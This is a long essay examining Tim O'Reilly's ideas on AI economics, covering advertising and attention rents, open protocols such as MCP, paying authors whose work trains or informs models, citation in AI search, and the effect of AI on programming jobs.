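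The economist George Stigler defended advertising in 1961, arguing that buyers can search fairly easily and that ads help them by telling them what exists. Strauss answers that this made sense when information was scarce. Amazon's algorithm has already compared the products, so an ad that pushes down its top result leaves the shopper less informed. That is a good answer for established products but not for new ones, because Amazon's ordinary ranking relies on past clicks and purchases. A new product has none, so an ad may be its only way onto the first page. How often ads work this way depends on who buys them. Amazon knows who the buyers are, and this is the kind of operating metric O'Reilly wants companies to disclose.

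### Will chatbots go the same way?

The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for platforms that are good to their users at first, then favour business customers at the users' expense, and finally exploit both. O'Reilly and Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project hoping to record "what good looks like before it gets enshittified", a goal that assumed AI companies were still treating users well. In his 2024 talk, Strauss noted that chatbots were not yet profitable and predicted, "To make profits they will have to degrade quality."

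In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. The next month, Anthropic promised to keep its Claude chatbot free of ads. OpenAI's design does not yet bear out Strauss's prediction, because it keeps the ads off to one side. The early Google that O'Reilly admires did the same before it changed its design.

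O'Reilly worries more about payments that users can't see. ChatGPT can display small interactive panels, or widgets, from other companies, and in his March 2026 essay for O'Reilly Media he asked who decides whether a traveller sees one from Booking.com or Airbnb. OpenAI says commercial considerations play no part. He found that "hard to take at face value" and objected that nobody outside OpenAI can check it. He offered no evidence that OpenAI sells the choice, and a company's widget may not appear simply because the company hasn't built one.

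A chatbot company could abuse users' trust more easily than Amazon can. Amazon's shoppers can scroll past the ads to the ordinary results, but someone who asks a chatbot for a hotel may get two suggestions and no list to compare them with. But many people and businesses pay for AI directly, and a company that sells answers loses customers when the answers are bad. Strauss's prediction therefore seems too sweeping. It fits free services best, and OpenAI tested its ads on its free service and its cheapest paid plan.

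AI shopping agents would change the problem again, because the theory of attention rents assumes a busy human who looks only at the top of the page, whereas software can read every result. Power would then pass to whoever controls the agent. Donovan reports that Amazon's own AI recommendations sometimes include products that rank poorly in its search and omit the top-ranked ones, though the evidence is a single snapshot from one American account. He doubts this will last, because search was once like that too, before it filled with ads.

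### Winners chosen in advance

Investors are another reason O'Reilly expects trouble. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh popularised "blitzscaling", which means growing as fast as possible, at a loss if necessary, to take a market before anyone else can. In O'Reilly Media's *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley’s favorite growth strategy*, O'Reilly used the taxi apps Uber and Lyft as his example. As they prepared to sell shares to the public in 2019, there was talk of valuing Uber at $120 billion and Lyft at up to $30 billion, though neither had made a profit. In a passage that *Debunking blitzscaling* (2019) quotes, he pointed out that Google raised only $36 million before it went public and was already very profitable. Sidecar, a rival to Uber, had raised about the same amount as Google and went out of business, although its founder, Sunil Paul, had built the first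 service that matched riders and drivers by location in real time.

O'Reilly (2024) applied this to AI in *AI Has an Uber Problem*. He opened with Friedrich Hayek's argument that no single planner can gather all the knowledge an economy needs, which is why Hayek preferred markets. O'Reilly thinks venture capitalists now do the planner's job. In a newsletter, O'Reilly Media's *AI has an Uber problem* (2024), he wrote that a few rich investors act "as a kind of central committee" and that "the market no longer picks the winners". An AI company with billions to spend can give its product away, so nobody finds out whether customers would pay what it costs, and a better product with less money behind it may never get a chance. Investors also expect the monopoly profits they paid for, so the winner has a motive to collect rents later.

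The comparison with Uber is only partly right. Uber spent much of its money subsidizing rides, which did not make the service any better once the subsidies ended. AI companies spend heavily on computing power, which makes their models more capable, and a small company could not have done that work on $36 million. Some of the concentration in AI therefore comes from the cost of the technology and would exist even with more patient investors.

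O'Reilly distinguishes healthy companies from extractive ones by the rule "Create more value than you capture." In Wired's *Tim O’Reilly’s Key to Creating the Next Big Thing* (2012), he explained it by comparing the economy to farming: "You grow great crops in great soil." The soil is what everyone shares, and monopolies take what they can from it without putting anything back.

The rule is too easy to satisfy if we add up everything a company does. Google saves people so much time that it could take a great deal from them and still create more than it captured. The rule is more useful when applied to a single change. In the kettle example, a platform that makes seller A buy back its old position captures $10 and creates nothing. Strauss suggests using the ordinary ranking as the benchmark. An auditor could show some users results without ads, then compare them with other users on what they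 pay, how many products they return and what sellers keep after advertising. For a chatbot, the auditor could compare its recommendations with those of a version that has no information about who pays. The benchmark would be imperfect on Amazon, because the ordinary ranking learns partly from clicks that past ads produced. Only the company can run such a test, unless a regulator makes it cooperate.

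### Protocols as disclosures

In 2025 O'Reilly began to describe protocols as a form of disclosure. In an introduction for O'Reilly Media, Strauss quoted O'Reilly's view that a protocol does more than a warning label or a report to a regulator, because it lets independent parties act without central direction. O'Reilly's usual example is HTTP, the protocol of the web. When a browser asks a website for a page, it also sends a line identifying itself. The site's software reads that line and can immediately answer Chrome differently from a text-only program, without anyone reporting it to a regulator.

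His main example in AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data. A company that wants AI systems to use its calendar, for instance, runs a program called an MCP server. When an AI application connects, the server sends a list of its functions, such as finding a free hour or adding a meeting, and the information each one needs. The model chooses a function, the application sends the request in the agreed format, and the server returns the result. Ten applications and a hundred services could need 1,000 separate connections without a shared protocol, whereas each application and service has to implement MCP only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

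Before MCP, O'Reilly thought the chatbot companies were racing to become the next Windows, the one platform everyone has to write for. In the March essay, he wrote that after MCP the market looked more like the web, and "there could be many winners". He added that this holds even if another protocol replaces MCP.

He expects extensions to help too. In 1995 the press was asking whether Netscape or Microsoft would control the web, and both were packing features into their own server software. Neither company ended up in control, O'Reilly writes in *Why Open Source Matters for AI*. The free Apache server stayed simple but let anyone add features without asking permission, so many developers competed to improve it. MCP has a similar extension system. One proposed addition, Server Cards, would let a service publish its prices and login method in a form that an agent can read before connecting.

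In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) expected models to become interchangeable and companies to compete by hoarding what they call context: the files, conversations and preferences that make an assistant useful to a particular person. This could still lock users in. If an architect has worked with one chatbot for a year, it has her drawings, her clients' tastes and her usual suppliers on record, so a rival with an equally good model would give her worse answers for months. AI Frontiers' *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* makes the same argument and describes a flywheel in which more context brings better results, which bring more users and still more context. It also concedes that MCP can reach only the data that a company already makes available to outside software, so the protocol couldn't fetch the architect's records if the chatbot's owner withheld them.

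The AI Disclosures Project has since launched an Open Memory Protocol Initiative, which *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* describes as open specifications for portable AI memory. With a common format, the architect could take her records to another assistant. Getting companies to adopt it is difficult. A newcomer would gladly import memories, but the market leader, whose cooperation matters most, has good reason not to export them. Even a full transfer might not make switching easy, because people get used to a particular model's manner. In July 2026, O'Reilly described a model's "culture" as a kind of lock-in.

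In *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era*, a speech recorded for the programmers' conference PyCon Ireland on 20 November, O'Reilly (2026) made the case more passionately. He modelled the speech on Pádraig Pearse's 1915 oration at the grave of an Irish rebel, with independent developers as the rebels and "the lords of Silicon Valley" as the British. He argued that in every wave of technology, people first invent the technology and only later find the business arrangements that make the most of it. AI still lacks these arrangements, and he urged the programmers to invent them by deciding what to share, how others can examine and improve it, and how contributors can earn a living.

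### Would open protocols be enough?

Most of the successes in that speech fit his case poorly. He credited Google with making the web profitable through its search ranking and ad auction, Amazon with making online shopping work through its warehouses, and Uber and Lyft with turning the smartphone's GPS into a business. In each case a private company became very powerful by supplying the missing arrangement. Unix, his other example, led to an economy of shared software, but Google also built its business on open-source software.

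His theory of attention rents explains why this keeps happening. An open protocol lets anybody publish a page or offer a tool, so there are soon too many to look through, and whoever ranks them gains power. HTTP stayed open, but Google still came to dominate search. MCP could have the same effect, since a chatbot that can reach thousands of services has to choose among them for the user. OpenAI built ChatGPT's widgets on MCP, but Booking.com and Airbnb can both follow the protocol and still not know why ChatGPT picked one over the other.

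O'Reilly sees this problem, and his March essay calls for a neutral way of choosing among services, like Google's early search ranking. But he does not say who would make a chatbot company adopt one. In 2024 Strauss told an audience of competition economists that more competition was "unlikely to solve many harms we see online", and suggested that American regulators treat excessive advertising as an unfair method of competition. If he is right, protocols need the kind of regulation that the project had largely stopped hoping for.

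Competition from other chatbots would still help if people could switch easily, so portable memory may limit attention rents more than MCP does. With portable memory, a traveller who suspects ChatGPT of favouring a sponsor could take her history to another chatbot. But the Amazon studies suggest that many users wouldn't notice the favouritism.

The sponsor of a protocol may also keep control of it. O'Reilly discussed an example with GeekWire (2018) in the week that the European Commission fined Google over Android. Google had offered Android to phone makers as a free and open system, then steered it towards its own interests. Anthropic reduced this risk for MCP in December 2025 by handing the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. No single company now owns MCP, though large AI companies still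 pay for much of the work and could steer it together.

Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025), members of O'Reilly's own project, warned in *MCP in Practice* that without safeguards protocols "may simply relocate bottlenecks", for example to a few servers on which everyone depends. They recommended that operators of widely used servers publish their user numbers, whom they refuse and how they limit traffic. They also wanted AI applications to be able to switch between providers and do more of the work on users' own machines.

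O'Reilly takes comfort from history. According to *Tim O'Reilly keynote* (Tamari, 2026), he said in a keynote on 2 December 2026 that technology alternates between open innovation and enclosure by companies, and that people working "for the love of it" eventually escape every enclosure. But escape can take a long time. Google has dominated web search for more than twenty years, and the sellers who pay Amazon for placement today can't wait that long.

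Even with open protocols, the cost of computing could limit the number of winners, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. But the evidence as of late 2026 is somewhat encouraging for O'Reilly, since the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and adapt, are only months behind the leading closed models.

A lag that short limits what a closed company can charge for anything but its newest abilities, and any firm with enough hardware can offer the open model to customers. Users can therefore switch if a company starts selling its chatbot's recommendations. But outsiders can't yet improve open-weight models piece by piece, as thousands can with Linux. They can adapt a released model, but they depend on a well-funded company to train the next one and give it away. That company may be one O'Reilly warns about, since Google and Meta have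 both released open-weight models.

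## How does he think authors and workers should share in what AI earns?

O'Reilly thinks an AI company should pay authors when it uses their work to answer a question, and that experts should be able to sell know-how to AI agents much as they now sell books. He also wants employers to use AI to extend what their staff can do, and to share the gains with them through higher pay or shorter hours. He has fairly good evidence that AI companies use writers' work without credit. It is less clear that anything will make the companies pay, or that human expertise will sell for as much as the models improve.

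### The paywalled books

In April 2025 the AI Disclosures Project published a test of whether OpenAI had trained its models on books it had no licence to use. The books came from O'Reilly's own company, which offers part of each as a free preview and keeps the rest behind a paywall.

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, which they have since revised, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) cut 34 books into 13,962 passages of about 120 words. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases of each passage. The researchers then showed an OpenAI model the original and its three paraphrases and asked which one came word for word from the book. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers repeated the question with the options in all 24 possible orders and averaged the results for each book.

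A capable model can often recognise human prose it has never seen. GPT-4o picked the true passage 78% of the time even in books published after its training data ended. The researchers therefore tested whether it did better on older books, which it could have seen in training. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means age makes no difference, and 1 means every older book outscores every newer one.

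| Model | Training data ended | Paywalled text | Free previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

For GPT-4o, the researchers paired each of 19 older books with each of five newer ones. On paywalled text, the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the "older" and "newer" labels 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles gave a result at least as strong. The result held when any single book was removed, and GPT-4o still recognised the older books when two other models wrote the paraphrases. GPT-4o Mini scored low even though its training data ended in the same month as GPT-4o's, which suggests that changes in writing style over time were not responsible, though a smaller model may memorise less.

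The sample had only five newer books, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Two of the five had been partly available as drafts before the cutoff, which probably made the measured effect too small. GPT-4o scored higher on paywalled text than on previews, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared passages just before and just after the paywall, where the free text scored 0.80 and the paywalled text 0.74.

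The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o had seen some of the paywalled text, but it cannot show how OpenAI got it. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but passages could also have reached the model through online quotations or text that users pasted in. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't settle the question. Rosenblat and his co-authors declare that O'Reilly runs the books' publisher and that the O'Reilly Foundation partly funded the study. O'Reilly was less careful in his October 2026 essay *Human-Pilled*, where he wrote that AI companies had "more or less pirated our books".

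### Paying for answers

In *How to Fix "AI's Original Sin"* (2024), O'Reilly mainly proposed that AI companies "pay for the output, not the training", though he also asked developers to respect paywalls and other signs that an owner objects to copying. He argued that only the richest AI companies can afford big licences in advance, so training fees would protect them from smaller rivals. Intermediaries also often keep the fees instead of passing them on to writers, and a single payment cannot support an author for long because the licensee keeps what the work earns later.

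Paying authors when a model's output uses their work requires a record of what went into the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation provides one because the system searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Loukides and O'Reilly (2023) gave the example of a programmer whose currency-conversion code appears in a book. If a model reproduces the code for a reader, the publisher can trace it and pay the programmer a royalty.

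O'Reilly Media has built such a system, O'Reilly Answers, with the start-up Miso. According to *The New O'Reilly Answers*, the system cites the passages it uses, replies "I don't know" when it can't find any, and pays authors based on their contribution to each answer.

This works because the company already has contracts with everyone in the collection. A general chatbot also draws on its training data, which leaves no list of sources. Answers has the same gap because it runs on Meta's Llama 3, which authors have accused Meta of training on pirated books. Authors earn money when Answers retrieves their work, but the people whose writing Llama was trained on do not. O'Reilly suggested paying by similarity instead, but acknowledged that if a song sounds like Taylor Swift and she has a thousand imitators, most of the money could go to them.

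### Who gets credit now

Chatbots that search the web could credit their sources more easily, and in June 2025 O'Reilly's project reported on whether they did. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 13,929 answers from 11 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The questions came from users of LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. For each answer, the researchers counted the relevant pages in the model's search log and subtracted the number it cited.

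Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, and in 34% it recorded no search. Perplexity's Sonar typically read ten pages and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to cite almost everything it read, but the researchers suspect that OpenAI removes uncited pages from the log, partly because 7% of the model's citations were missing from it. When two models answered the same question, the best versions added about 0.45 citations for each extra page they read and the worst added 0.19. Versions from the same company differed more than the companies differed from each other, so a company could probably give much more credit if it chose to.

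Strauss and colleagues call the uncited pages "exploitation", which is too strong. They assume that every page in the log was relevant and used, but a model that opens ten pages may find the same fact in all of them. They also count answering without searching as exploitation, though that may be sensible for a simple question. The data come from the interface for programmers in spring 2025, so today's consumer apps may behave differently.

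The researchers want each log entry to include a standard identifier for the page and a score for its relevance, so that publishers could count uses and bill for them. A citation alone may earn a publisher nothing, since a reader satisfied with the answer has no need to click. O'Reilly worried about this in 2024, but guessed that there would be winners and losers and it was "too early for sites to panic or to sue".

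### The fair-use defence

AI companies reply that they owe nothing for training. American copyright law allows "fair use" of protected work without permission, and courts consider, among other things, whether the use has a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The companies argue that a model learns patterns from a book without keeping a readable copy, and that few people will use a chatbot in place of the book. Sy Damle, a lawyer for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the practical argument that developers need so much data that even collective licensing "really can't work".

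O'Reilly accepts much of the first argument and answers it on economic grounds. He argues that a summary of a news article can replace the article whether or not the summary is legal, and that AI companies will run short of good material if they ruin the people who produce it. He is probably right about the industry as a whole. But a company that pays for articles bears the full cost, while its rivals benefit equally from the survival of journalism, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. Appealing to their long-term interest will not change that, though a law or a court ruling might.

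US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation" (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

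The Anthropic settlement suggests that a company can owe a great deal for how it obtained a book, even if training on the book is lawful. The paywall study could not determine how books were obtained, so a rule requiring companies to disclose their sources would help authors more than another study like it.

### Markets for skills

By March 2026 O'Reilly was treating payment as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and works out rules that lead self-interested people to produce it. In his essay for O'Reilly Media, he credited Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for founding the field, with the insight that people won't reliably reveal what they know unless they benefit from doing so. Writers who block AI crawlers are behaving as Hurwicz would expect. O'Reilly says AI lacks the "mechanisms" that would make sharing worthwhile. The AI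 Disclosures Project describes these as the rules that decide "who gets paid, who gets credit, and who gets to take part".

His most developed proposal is a market in skills. A skill is a package of written instructions that an agent reads before it does a job. For example, an accountant who specialises in small charities might write down how to close a charity's books at year-end and which mistakes to check for. A registry would list the skill so that agents could find it. A neutral search engine, like Google's in its early years, would rank it against similar ones. A payment system would charge for each use, and a trusted body would certify the skill and make sure someone updated it when the tax rules changed. Parts of this exist, including a few curated marketplaces, but O'Reilly wrote that the wider community of skill writers still had no way to sell their work. His project's marketplace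 is a work in progress.

His favourite precedent is YouTube's Content ID. Record labels and other owners give YouTube copies of their works, and it checks every upload against them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience, or run advertisements on it and take a share of the revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that advertisements on a fan's dance video set to a hit song would earn $100. If the label runs them, YouTube might keep $45 and the label $55, while the fan gets an audience but no money. Nobody would have earned anything if the label had blocked the video, so none of the three is worse off. O'Reilly credits this arrangement with a "vibrant creator economy".

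YouTube probably gained the most bargaining power, because it owns the matching system, writes the rules for disputes and handles the money. The big labels also did well, because the law already let them demand the removal of a video, which gave YouTube good reason to offer them a share. Small musicians gained less, since YouTube admits only owners with substantial catalogues to Content ID. O'Reilly heard the story from a Google engineer and says he doesn't know how the company made the decision. He wants a market in which "no single gatekeeper captures the bulk of the benefit", which makes Content ID a doubtful model.

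Authors are also in a weaker position than the labels were. They can block crawlers or charge for access, which gives them some power over retrieval, but they can't easily make a company remove a book from a model it has already trained. If the courts decide that training is fair use, authors will have nothing to bargain with over training. O'Reilly wrote in 2024 that the fine points of copyright law seemed "less important" than who gets what and why, but for training, the law may largely decide who gets what.

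O'Reilly has a financial stake in this market. On 7 October 2026 O'Reilly Media (2026) launched Expert Intelligence, which lets a customer's AI tools consult the company's library through the Model Context Protocol and supplies skills for particular jobs. The product page, *O'Reilly Expert Intelligence*, reports a benchmark of 60 questions in which all of O'Reilly's sources named an author, compared with about a third of the sources that general AI tools cited. Because O'Reilly's library consists of books with named authors, it was bound to win that comparison, and the result is weak evidence of whose advice is better. The first customers pay a flat fee for unlimited use. If royalties come out of that fee, authors will earn less per answer as agents make more queries.

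### Will there be more programmers or fewer?

O'Reilly has argued for using AI to help workers since at least July 2016, when he published the essay "Don't replace people. Augment them." He applies the idea most often to programmers. In February 2025, he wrote of the prediction that they would soon lose their jobs, "I don't buy it" (reproduced in Conffab, 2025). The first programmers connected circuits by hand, and later ones flipped switches, then wrote in languages closer and closer to English. Each change made old skills obsolete. But software also became cheaper and people wanted much more of it, so there were "more programmers than ever", according to the O'Reilly Media essay.

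He returned to the subject in April 2026 with *The World Needs More Software Engineers*, based on a conversation with Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box. Levie argued that engineers cluster in technology companies because software costs too much to be worth building elsewhere. He said that if agents make an engineer two to ten times as productive, thousands of other businesses will want one. He called this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

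Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If AI lets each programmer produce k times as much, and the price of software falls in proportion, the number of programmers changes by a factor of k^(e−1), where e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. When k is 4 and e is 1.5, customers buy eight times as much software and the number of programmers doubles. If e is instead 0.5, customers buy only twice as much and half the programmers lose their jobs.

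The formula assumes that software still needs programmers, as the better engines Jevons wrote about still needed coal. If agents can do a job alone, cheaper software will increase demand for computing power but may not increase demand for engineers. Programmers had to operate all the earlier tools in O'Reilly's history, so those tools don't show what happens when a tool can work without one.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. The News International's *Box CEO says AI is driving hiring, not layoffs* (2026) reported that Box had created 13 new kinds of job and expected to pass 3,000 employees, but also that Meta and Coinbase had cited AI when they laid people off. Practitioners at a retreat described on Willison's blog (2026) thought that junior developers had never been more profitable to employ, and worried more about mid-level engineers. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found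 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using payroll data, that employment of American developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly a fifth between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers had held steady. AI may not explain all of that fall, but the fall is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of engineers. O'Reilly conceded in April that the net effect on software jobs was not yet clear.

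A project at GitHub fits both sides of the argument. "The Codebase Rewrite is Back" (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) described how one engineer, backed by a team, used agents to rebuild a system of more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. As Levie would predict, GitHub might never have paid for the project at the old price, but the project also needed far less labour.

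### Who will buy what AI produces?

In *The AI economy's missing plumbing*, O'Reilly makes a second argument about jobs, which applies beyond programming. He asks who the customers will be if companies replace large numbers of workers with AI, since most buyers live on wages. He praises Henry Ford for paying workers enough to afford his cars, and wants companies to share the gains from AI through higher pay, shorter hours, profit-sharing or retraining. He suggests that governments might tax labour less and capital gains more.

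Ford is a poor example here. Historians usually say he raised pay in 1914 because his workers were quitting so quickly, and no carmaker can profit by raising wages just to sell more cars to its own staff, who spend most of the money elsewhere. Each company benefits when other companies pay well, but this gives it no reason to raise its own wages. The tax proposal deals with this problem, but the appeal to employers does not. Total spending also does not have to collapse when wages fall, because the owners of AI companies can spend their profits on luxuries or more data centres. The economy could then keep growing while most people got little from it, so O'Reilly's case for sharing is stronger as an argument about fairness than as a warning about demand.

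### What human expertise is worth

In *Human-Pilled*, O'Reilly tried to identify what people will still be able to sell. He began with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who concluded in 2019 that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built on human expertise. O'Reilly agrees that "brute force wins out in the end." But he thinks a model that has absorbed everything gives rather general answers until a person, or an expert's work, focuses it.

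His main example comes from his own company. A manager there wanted to hire another engineer, and an AI agent that examined the department's work also recommended it. Andrew Odewahn, the chief technology officer, then had the agent consult Expert Intelligence. This time the agent drew on a Google book about keeping large systems running, and concluded that the team was doing too much repetitive manual work and that another hire would make things worse. It recommended that the team find out where the work came from and reorganise.

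The second answer sounds better, though O'Reilly doesn't report whether it proved right. He also says that much of the book's content was already in the model, and that the answer changed because Odewahn told it to consult particular experts. O'Reilly calls phrases that summon a whole body of knowledge "magic words". His example is "GTD", which is enough to make ChatGPT organise a task list by David Allen's Getting Things Done method. This is awkward for a market in expertise, because a user who can get Allen's method by typing three letters has no need to buy it from Allen. Experts will be able to charge for what the models don't know, such as this year's rules or what went wrong on a recent project, and for a guarantee that somebody has checked the advice.

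Agents are also getting better at working without such help. In "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The model still fell short on most projects, so O'Reilly is right that people have plenty to add for now. But a skill that agents need this year may be worthless next year, and experts would have to keep learning skills worth selling faster than the models absorb them. Battelle (2026), a former business partner of O'Reilly's, quotes him in *Missing Mechanisms* as saying that the game should be "human flourishing", with new ways for people to create and share. If brute force wins in the end, as O'Reilly expects, most people's share will depend more on his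 tax proposal than on a market for skills.
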